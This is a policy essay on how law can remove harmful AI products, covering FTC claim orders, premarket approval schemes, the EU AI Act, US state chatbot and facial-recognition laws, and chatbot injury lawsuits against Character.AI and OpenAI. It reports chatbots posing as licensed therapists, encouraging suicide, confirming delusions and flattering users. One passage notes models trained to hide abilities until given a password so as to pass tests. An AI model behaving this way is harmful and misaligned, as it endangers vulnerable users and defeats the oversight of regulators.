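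A chatbot can make claims of its own, unlike a bottle of water. *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026) discusses a state lawsuit over "psychiatrist" bots on Character.AI. The Federal Trade Commission's 1931 order covered Bailey's "agents, representatives, servants, and employees", a phrase that then meant people. If a company is responsible for what its tools do, as Ferguson argues, then a chatbot that tells a user it is a licensed therapist has made a false claim on the company's behalf. The case is harder when a user designed the character, and the company could defend itself much as Rytr did.

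A seller that stops claiming its software treats depression may also avoid FDA review, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the FDA's 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026. Seven states have gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*.

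### Products that work as described

Policing false claims does nothing about a product that works as advertised but injures people, as luminous paint did. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about AI, since they worry about facial recognition partly because it can work so well for surveillance. The problem arises even in the Cox case. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports the FTC's view that the service would have broken the law even if it had worked.

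Policing claims also misses uses that nobody advertised. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit over advice from ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. An order barring OpenAI from calling ChatGPT a therapist would not have changed that conversation.

The usual reply is that the FTC can stop unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In December 2023 the agency used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC barred the company from using such systems for security for five years, and the ban did not depend on a false advertisement.

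But the unfairness power has limits. In the Rytr decision the Commission required evidence of actual or likely injury, and counted the tool's honest uses in its favour. A general-purpose chatbot has many honest uses, so the FTC would probably have to target one narrow function, such as long conversations with people in crisis, and show that this function did more harm than good. It would then be restricting a product, and would need much the same evidence as for a ban.

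### Sellers who return

The 1931 order covered only Radithor, so Bailey could still start other radium companies. AI sellers change names too. Workado used to be Content at Scale, and FBA Machine also traded as Passive Scaling.

Modern orders are harder to escape because they can bind the owners personally and cover a whole line of business. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, five related companies and their three owners over false claims about earnings, refunds and the performance of their products. The settlement bans them from marketing business opportunities under any name. In January 2026 the operators of Growth Cave, who had claimed their "AI software" would do nearly all the work of setting up an online course, accepted a similar ban. Everything-PR notes that they also may not make misleading claims about the use of AI.

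The financial penalty is less of a deterrent. CFO Dive reports that Air AI's operators will pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of an $18 million judgment, because they cannot afford the rest. The FTC's complaint alleged that their conduct began in February 2023, so they had about two and a half years of sales before the agency sued. They can also still sell other kinds of AI products, much as Bailey moved on to seaweed tablets.

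## The view that some AI uses need permission or prohibition

An order against false claims leaves the product on sale, so some critics want the law to regulate AI products themselves. One proposal is to require premarket approval for AI models, and another is to ban or restrict only particular uses, such as therapy by chatbot. Many governments have tried bans, but outside China, premarket approval for general-purpose models is still mostly a proposal.

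### How approval would work

Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the seller, as American drug law has done since 1962. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, called for a similar system for AI in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

Supporters also cite aviation's safety record. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, note that an American or Canadian passenger in 1959 faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The figure for the United States and the European Union is now about 1 in 29 million. They credit regulation, though better engines and navigation must account for some of the gain. They also cite the philosopher David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its harms and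 hard to change afterwards. Requiring approval moves the search for harms to the early period, when the technology is still easy to change.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It imagines a new federal agency and works as follows:

1. A developer reports how much computation it plans to use to train a model. Only models above 10^26 arithmetic operations enter the process.
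2. Before training starts, the developer predicts how capable the model will be at various stages and describes its security. A board of officials and independent experts decides whether training may begin.
3. During training, the agency checks the predictions and can order a pause if the model far exceeds them. It also writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans a test for each.
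4. After training, the developer runs the tests. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, ideally without saying which.
5. If the board is satisfied, it issues a document stating where and how the developer may release the model. Any other release is illegal.
6. After release, the developer reports incidents and repeats some tests, and the agency can suspend or revoke its approval.

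The requirements are the standard a model has to meet. Aviation requirements are very specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* suggests that a model for public release might have to keep its biased answers to a standard set of questions below a limit, but it does not attempt a full list of requirements.

Updates get lighter treatment. A developer would notify the agency before retraining a released model to fix a fault, and depending on the size of the change, someone would rerun a sample of the tests while the model stayed in use. If this scheme had covered the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, the update could easily have passed, because a regulator working from a list written earlier might have been no better prepared than OpenAI to test for flattery.

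China already has something close to an approval system for generative AI. Since August 2023, companies offering it to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Under official guidance, at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions should be acceptable, and much of what counts as unacceptable is political. The system shows that a government can check chatbots before release, but it provides little evidence about whether such checks would catch bad medical advice.

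### Why the drug model may not fit

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would suit the most advanced models. A pill has a fixed formula, but developers keep changing their models and other companies build on them, so it is hard to say what the product is. The harms are also poorly understood, and responsibility is spread among many companies.

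Carpenter and Ezell think AI is a poor match for a system made for "large samples and well-defined risks". Drug reviewers can draw on decades of data about side effects. The committee that set the 1941 limit for radium workers had very little data, but it could measure the radium in each worker's body. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for the harm a chatbot may do. *Certified Safe* accepts much of this criticism. It rates five of the twelve obstacles it grades as deep, including the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements and of proving that a model meets them.

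A developer could also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have shown that developers can train a model to hide its abilities until it receives a password, which would defeat a regulator's tests in much the same way. Even the FAA, the scheme's main inspiration, agreed to relax a requirement for Boeing's 737 MAX while Boeing concealed problems with the aircraft.

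In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check developers' claims using confidential information. They define four levels of assurance and say that the top two, which include ruling out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Auditing avoids giving a regulator a veto, but these two problems would weaken a regulator's approval decision at least as much as an audit.

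The size threshold is another weak point. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one at its threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If a regulator kept the threshold fixed, it would receive many more applications from small developers, while better training methods would allow some dangerous models to fall below the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of those models.

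Unlike claim control, approval gives a company that expects to need permission for its next model a strong reason not to deceive the regulator about this one. That would probably influence a large developer, but it would have done little to restrain William Bailey, who went from one short-lived company to the next.

*Certified Safe* would certify models but not the products other companies build with them, which is the bigger problem for anyone trying to remove particular uses. A developer could get approval for a model that a deployer then uses to score benefit claims or run a companion for lonely teenagers. The scheme's conditions could rule out some of these uses, but its main purpose is to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons.

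Approval of uses already exists in medicine, where the FDA reviews software that diagnoses or treats disease, although a seller can often avoid review by changing its claims. Some proposals would adapt medical approval to products that change:

- A commission set up by the British medicines regulator has recommended provisional approval for medical AI, on the model of a learner driver's L-plates. Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, says that manufacturers would have to prove safety in real use before receiving full approval.
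- Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants a separate set of rules for AI that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) instead proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI and having them police their own profession. Engineers might then feel able to refuse bad projects. But a doctor, Charles Moyar, prescribed Radithor to Eben Byers, and physicians injected radium into patients at Elgin State Hospital. Professional standards did not protect patients while the profession was mistaken about radium.

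In the United States, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in July 2026 that the administration would not require formal licensing of AI, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft bill that September. The bill would let the government block certain highly capable models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. This is weaker than drug approval, because a release would be legal unless the government objected.

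### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans specific practices. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and regulators could impose fines from 2 August that year, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

| Prohibited practice | Main limits and exceptions |
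|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make harmful decisions | The harm must be significant, or reasonably likely to be |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour | The same test of harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits | Applies where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
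| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Sorting people by face or body to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data |
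| Identifying people live in public places for police purposes | Searching for victims of certain crimes and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

For the last of these, police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority, and a national law that allows it.

The Act classes other uses as "high-risk", including software for hiring, credit, exams and public benefits. Developers of these systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Those rules were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

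The delay of the high-risk rules until late 2027 matters for public agencies, because systems such as Australia's robodebt, which wrongly accused people of owing money, are closer to the high-risk category than to the banned one. Live facial recognition by police is mostly illegal, but running recorded footage through the same software the next day falls under the high-risk rules instead. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law against events such as Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke Article 5, and whether it did depends partly on how quickly police process the pictures.

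Few companies, if any, are known to have withdrawn a product because of Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Some of the banned practices were already rare in Europe or illegal under other laws. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France had each fined the American firm Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 under data protection law for collecting people's photographs without permission. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and has resisted paying, and a new ban does not make fines against it easier to collect.

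Courts have also stopped systems without relying on an AI law. In 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, on human rights grounds. Eguiluz and colleagues say the ruling led to the Dutch government's resignation, but the government resigned in 2021 over a separate childcare benefits scandal. The clearest effect of Article 5 so far is probably on what companies and police forces decide not to start, which is hard to observe.

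### American rules on chatbots and facial recognition

American states and cities have passed narrower rules. The table gives some of the main ones.

| Place | Rule | In force | What remains legal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | August 2025 | Administrative help for therapists, self-help material, peer support, religious counselling | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation |
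| New York | Companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not human | November 2025 | Companion chatbots for all ages | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Similar duties, plus break reminders and limits on sexual content for users known to be minors | January 2026 | Customer service bots, many game characters, voice assistants | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
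| San Francisco | City departments, including the police, may not use facial recognition | Mid-2019 | Private use, federally controlled areas of the airport and port | Lawsuits against the city |
| Portland, Oregon | Private businesses may not use facial recognition in places open to the public; a separate rule covers city agencies | January 2021 | Unlocking one's own device | Injured people, $1,000 a day |

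The Illinois law led one small company, Slingshot AI, to stop offering its therapy app, Ash, in the state. Another, Earkick, had described its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor". It began calling it a chatbot for self-care and kept it available in Illinois. An order against false claims would also have allowed Earkick to relabel its chatbot this way. The law probably does not cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not offer it as therapy, and people in Illinois can still describe suicidal thoughts to it.

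Some other state laws on AI therapy regulate claims more than products. Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, forbids sellers from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. A Tennessee law that took effect in July 2026 bars AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional.

On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the companion chatbot law in the table and vetoed a stricter bill. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, which would have come close to the burden of proof in drug law. Newsom objected that it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Sixteen days later Character.AI announced its own restrictions on minors. The signed law did not require them and was not yet in force, so the lawsuits and the threat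 of tougher laws probably influenced the company more.

Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Both restrict designs that encourage minors to become emotionally dependent, which goes beyond the reminders that New York and California require. Users can sue under both laws, so enforcement will not depend only on busy state officials.

The city bans on facial recognition are older, so there is more to learn from how they worked. San Francisco's was the first in the country, and more than a dozen other cities followed over the next two years. Many of these cities had never used the technology, so their bans did more to prevent purchases than to end existing use.

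Police got around some of the bans by asking other forces to run searches for them, since a city's ban applies only to its own police. San Francisco officers did this at least five times after 2019, apparently without getting a match, and officers in Austin, Texas, did it more often.

Other places loosened their rules within a year or two:

- Vermont banned police use in 2020 and the next year allowed it in investigations of child sexual exploitation.
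- Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval from July 2021. A year later it allowed several uses, provided the software scored at least 98% accuracy in a federal test.
- New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022, when the city's murder rate was among the highest in the country.

New Orleans also shows how weak the remaining limits could be. Its 2022 rules let officers search for a particular suspect but did not allow live tracking of people in the street. In May 2025 journalists revealed that police had received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, and that the alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. Police had paused the alerts a few weeks earlier. The city's own reporting rules had not brought the breach to light. The city had already relaxed its ban, so the case does not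 prove that bans fail.

Support for these bans depended partly on which harm people had in mind. In 2020 the public debate centred on racial bias and wrongful arrest. Two years later many councils were more worried about crime, and police could describe suspects they might have caught without the bans. Nobody campaigned to bring back Radithor, because it had no such benefit. Bans on products that work for their users are likely to keep facing pressure for repeal.

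### The attempt to override state laws

AI companies complain that they cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, and the federal government has tried several times to override the states. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. By November Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

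President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when such laws conflict with federal rules against deception. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California, which has passed the most AI rules since 2016, had the most to lose. The Commission's disputed proposal on the "suppression of accuracy" followed. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and six months later states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

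In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that four leading developers would face audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The Senate draft that would let the government block models would also override state laws.

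Congress had not passed either by late November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) had reported in September that Congress was unlikely to act on the main dangers of AI before the November elections.

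The rules on chatbots and facial recognition may survive even if an override passes. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the House draft covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models", while a ban on offering AI therapy restricts a use. In his order, Trump also said the law he wanted from Congress should leave alone state laws on child safety and on how state governments use AI. The greater threat is to state rules for developers, such as California's requirements for the most advanced models. Much would depend on how courts distinguished developing a model from using it.

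Food manufacturers made a similar complaint before 1906. Those who sold nationally disliked printing different labels for different states, so many supported a federal law. The resulting national standard still let states add their own rules, as long as these did not obstruct the federal ones. In 1912 the Supreme Court let Indiana require sellers of animal feed to list the ingredients, and a year later it stopped Wisconsin from making grocers strip federally approved labels off corn syrup.

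The 1906 manufacturers accepted federal duties in return for uniform rules, while the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The 2026 drafts are closer to the 1906 arrangement because they include federal duties, but those duties mostly concern catastrophes. If courts read the drafts' override of state law broadly, a state worried about chatbots or benefit systems would lose more than it gained. States have sometimes acted on ordinary consumer hazards long before the federal government could, as they did with the shoe-fitting X-ray machine.

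## The view that the injured should sue

Some of the new chatbot laws let injured users sue, and supporters of liability want lawsuits to play a much larger part in removing harmful AI uses. Courts already exist, so nobody has to set up an agency, and they can judge harms that no regulator thought to test for. A plaintiff can also demand a company's internal documents and question its staff under oath. Much of what historians know about U.S. Radium comes from the files Raymond Berry kept from the dial painters' case. And a company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to drop a product that causes many of them.

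The dial painters' experience is also the main argument against this view, since hardly any of the women at the Orange plant received compensation. Much therefore depends on whether today's courts treat injured people better, which the chatbot lawsuits are beginning to test.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and died in February 2024, aged 14. According to her complaint, he became attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media, much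 as doctors had blamed phosphorus and syphilis for the dial painters' illnesses.

Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that one presented itself to Sewell as a licensed therapist.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others continue. She was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, which require a judge to assume that the plaintiff's facts are true and ask only whether they would support a legal claim, so she did not find that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

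No jury considered that question either. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and that the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy of CNN found that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available.

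### The private suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI responded that November that Adam's own misuse of the platform was to blame, according to Kang (2025) in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Product law often requires manufacturers to guard against misuse they could have foreseen, so this defence may depend on what OpenAI knew about how teenagers used ChatGPT.

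Many more suits followed. The table lists the main ones, together with the states' cases.

| Plaintiff | Court and date | Alleged harm | Main legal theories | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia | Federal court, Florida, October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Defective product, negligence, deception | Settled, January 2026 |
| The Raines | California state court, August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Defective product, negligence, unfair business practice | Joined with eleven other cases, February 2026 |
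| Seven users or families | California state courts, November 2025 | Four suicides, three cases of delusions | The same; four families also allege illegal help with suicide | Joined with the Raines' case |
| First County Bank, for the estate of Suzanne Adams | California state court, December 2025 | Killing of Adams by her son | Defective product, breach of consumer law | Joined with the Raines' case |
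| The son's estate | Federal court, California, December 2025 | The same killing, and the son's suicide | Defective product, negligence, failure to warn | Judge refused to pause the case, April 2026 |
| Florida | State court, June 2026 | Danger to the public, especially children | Much the same as the eight states | No ruling reported |
| Eight other states | Eight state courts, October 2026 | The same | False claims of safety, misuse of children's data | No ruling reported |

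The Suzanne Adams case matters for people who never chose to use a chatbot. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, believed that she was spying on him, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed the belief, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams could not have protected herself by cancelling a subscription. If her estate wins, OpenAI will have to account for harm to bystanders, which user ratings and falling sales would not have measured. OpenAI had asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to defer to the state case. He refused, partly because a company's knowledge of the risk of self-harm may differ from its knowledge of the risk of harm to others, the Daily Journal reports.

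OpenAI makes a broader argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Garcia*, Conway found a duty on the facts alleged because the company in that case had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. OpenAI's argument is stronger where the harm depends on a stranger's crime, unless his messages made his plan clear.

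Other plaintiffs complain of bad medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for her to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Suits like this cover unadvertised uses, which an order against false claims would miss.

In its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the Superior Court of California moved to bring twelve ChatGPT cases before a single judge and paused them until that judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines, who had sued first, opposed it. Lawyers for the other families expected to question at least 20 company witnesses and collect terabytes of records, work that the families could hardly pay for separately in each case. But coordination also delays the family whose case is furthest along. No jury seems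 to have reached a verdict in any chatbot injury case by early December 2026.

A lawsuit can occasionally stop a dangerous use much faster. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions. Within about a week a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order kept him from regaining access, which protected one person from one user.

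### The states' suits

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its suit named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Rinkerman (2026) notes that the state's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation of the company. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately in their own courts but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text.

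The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. They also accuse OpenAI of making its models flattering and human-like to keep people using them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

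OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that in August the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls. OpenAI said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

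These suits combine liability with the policing of claims. A state seeking penalties for deception can generally win without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a private case. If the states won only penalties, OpenAI could respond by promising less. But they also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and some want limits on self-improving AI models until their developers can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Judges are more likely to order something like age checks than to supervise AI research under a consumer law.

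Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although a Republican White House has been trying to stop states regulating AI. Proposals to override state law have mostly targeted laws written specifically for AI, so suits under ordinary consumer law would probably survive them.

### Product or service

Whether a chatbot is a product matters because strict liability lets someone injured by a defective product win without proving that its maker was careless. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence. Florida's courts follow a legal guide that gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. Judges have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected claims that a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* was a defective product because it inspired violence.

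Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, its characters' human mannerisms and the lack of a way to block indecent content, but not where she complained about the ideas the characters expressed. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver's car blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the fault lay in the app and not in any idea it conveyed.

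The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), arguing that nobody can describe the defects of such an app without describing what it communicates. He is right that the distinction is hard to draw for some features. Flattery, for example, comes from how a developer trains a model, but users see it only as words. The distinction works well enough, though, for age checks or a missing button to report abuse, which have nothing to do with any particular message.

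The lawyers suing OpenAI have stayed close to Conway's line. They complain of a memory that stores intimate details, imitation of human empathy, excessive agreement, prompts to keep talking and availability at any hour. If California's courts decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the plaintiffs can still argue negligence, but they will have to show that OpenAI behaved unreasonably. Congress could settle whether product liability applies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would extend it to AI systems.

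### Whether the output is protected speech

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the power of government, including courts, to punish speech. The company argued that users have a right to receive what its chatbot writes, not that the chatbot itself has rights. Conway accepted that the company could argue on its users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer.

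But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a decision made by an AI tool reflects any human's choice to express something.

Goldman objects that strings of words are by definition speech, and that the uncertainty is over who is speaking. The free-speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the order started by presuming the output was not expressive, and asked for an appeal court to review it promptly. The case settled before any appeal court ruled on the point.

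Goldman and FIRE probably have the stronger argument about chatbots' words. People read a chatbot's answers for their ideas, and a government that could freely punish those answers could suppress political ones. But a company can still be liable for harm done with words. In 1975 California's Supreme Court rejected a radio station's free-speech defence and held it responsible for a fatal crash after its contest encouraged teenagers to race across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Courts could similarly hold a company liable when its chatbot urges a suicidal child to act on those thoughts, and still protect the chatbot's opinions.

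### Developer or deployer

OpenAI developed ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so plaintiffs suing it need not choose between developer and deployer. The choice was harder in *Garcia* because Character.AI's founders had come from Google. Garcia alleged that they built the underlying technology there and that Google refused to release it in 2021 because of its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied the startup with specialised computing and in 2024 agreed a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence and brought the founders back.

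Conway let the case against Google proceed on two theories, that Google had made a component of a defective product and helped to integrate that component, and that it had knowingly assisted the startup. In 2023 the Supreme Court had ruled that Twitter was not liable for terrorists' use of a service open to everyone, but Conway thought Google's services were different because Google had tailored them to one customer. Google denied creating, designing or managing any part of the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

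Goldman fears that the component theory could make every developer liable for whatever its customers build, so that developers would stop letting others use their models. The order is probably narrower, because Conway relied on allegations that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its technology. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of businesses would have a better defence, and one that publishes an open-weight model might never learn who is using it. In those cases the injured person may be able to recover only from a small deployer. A family that won against a company like Air AI, whose operators could pay only a small fraction of the judgment against them, might collect very little.

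### When the limitation period starts

Limitation periods have mattered little in the chatbot cases so far, because the alleged harm came quickly and the families found the conversations soon afterwards. Garcia sued eight months after her son's death, and the Raines sued about four months after their son's. Irene La Porte, by contrast, was diagnosed more than a decade after she first painted dials.

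Slower injuries will run into the deadline for suing. If a chatbot tells someone that a mole is harmless, the cancer may not appear for years. California allows two years for most injury claims, but a court can count them from when the injured person learned, or should have learned, that something was wrong. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in a case about the pregnancy drug DES, that the period starts once a plaintiff suspects that someone's wrongdoing injured her, even if she cannot yet prove it.

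That rule is much more lenient than the one that barred La Porte's suit, but it might not have saved her case. She first suspected radium poisoning in 1927, but her dentist reassured her. A two-year period starting then would have ended in 1929, the year before her diagnosis. A chatbot that reassures a worried user could likewise lead them to miss the deadline to sue.

### The European directive

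The European Union has answered several of these questions by statute. Its revised product liability directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 to replace the country's 1989 act. If a government is late, an injured person there cannot rely directly on the directive against a company, because the directive itself binds only states.

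Under the directive:

- The maker of a defective component, which can include an AI model, is liable along with the maker of the finished product.
- A company stays responsible for defects that come from its own later updates.
- Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.
- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.
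- A claimant has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. There is normally a final cut-off ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

A rule like this would have served La Porte far better. She would have had three years from her diagnosis in October 1930 to sue, until October 1933, and the 25-year cut-off would have been many years away.

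The directive has gaps too. Its preamble says that information is not a product, which raises Conway's difficulty in another form. In 2021 the EU's highest court had already refused to treat a newspaper as defective after a reader followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. A chatbot's maker could argue that bad medical advice is the same kind of information, although a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, adapts its advice to each reader. The directive also leaves out free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial loss. Someone wrongly found to owe money because of a benefits algorithm would need to rely on another law. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make claims based on fault easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

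### Publicity, new laws and secret settlements

The dial painters' suits achieved more outside court than in it. The five New Jersey women got their money after a newspaper campaign, and the Ottawa women won only after Illinois passed a new law. Chatbot plaintiffs are having a similar influence much sooner. Garcia testified to the Senate in September 2025, eleven months after suing. Durbin and Hawley introduced their bill that autumn, California passed its companion chatbot law in October, and Character.AI then ended open-ended chat for minors. Her case was only one of several pressures on the company, but it made the danger widely known before any court had ruled on it.

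The suits may also have hastened the retirement of GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raines' case and the seven that followed. OpenAI retired it ten days after the court's coordination order, although the model's low use is enough to explain the decision.

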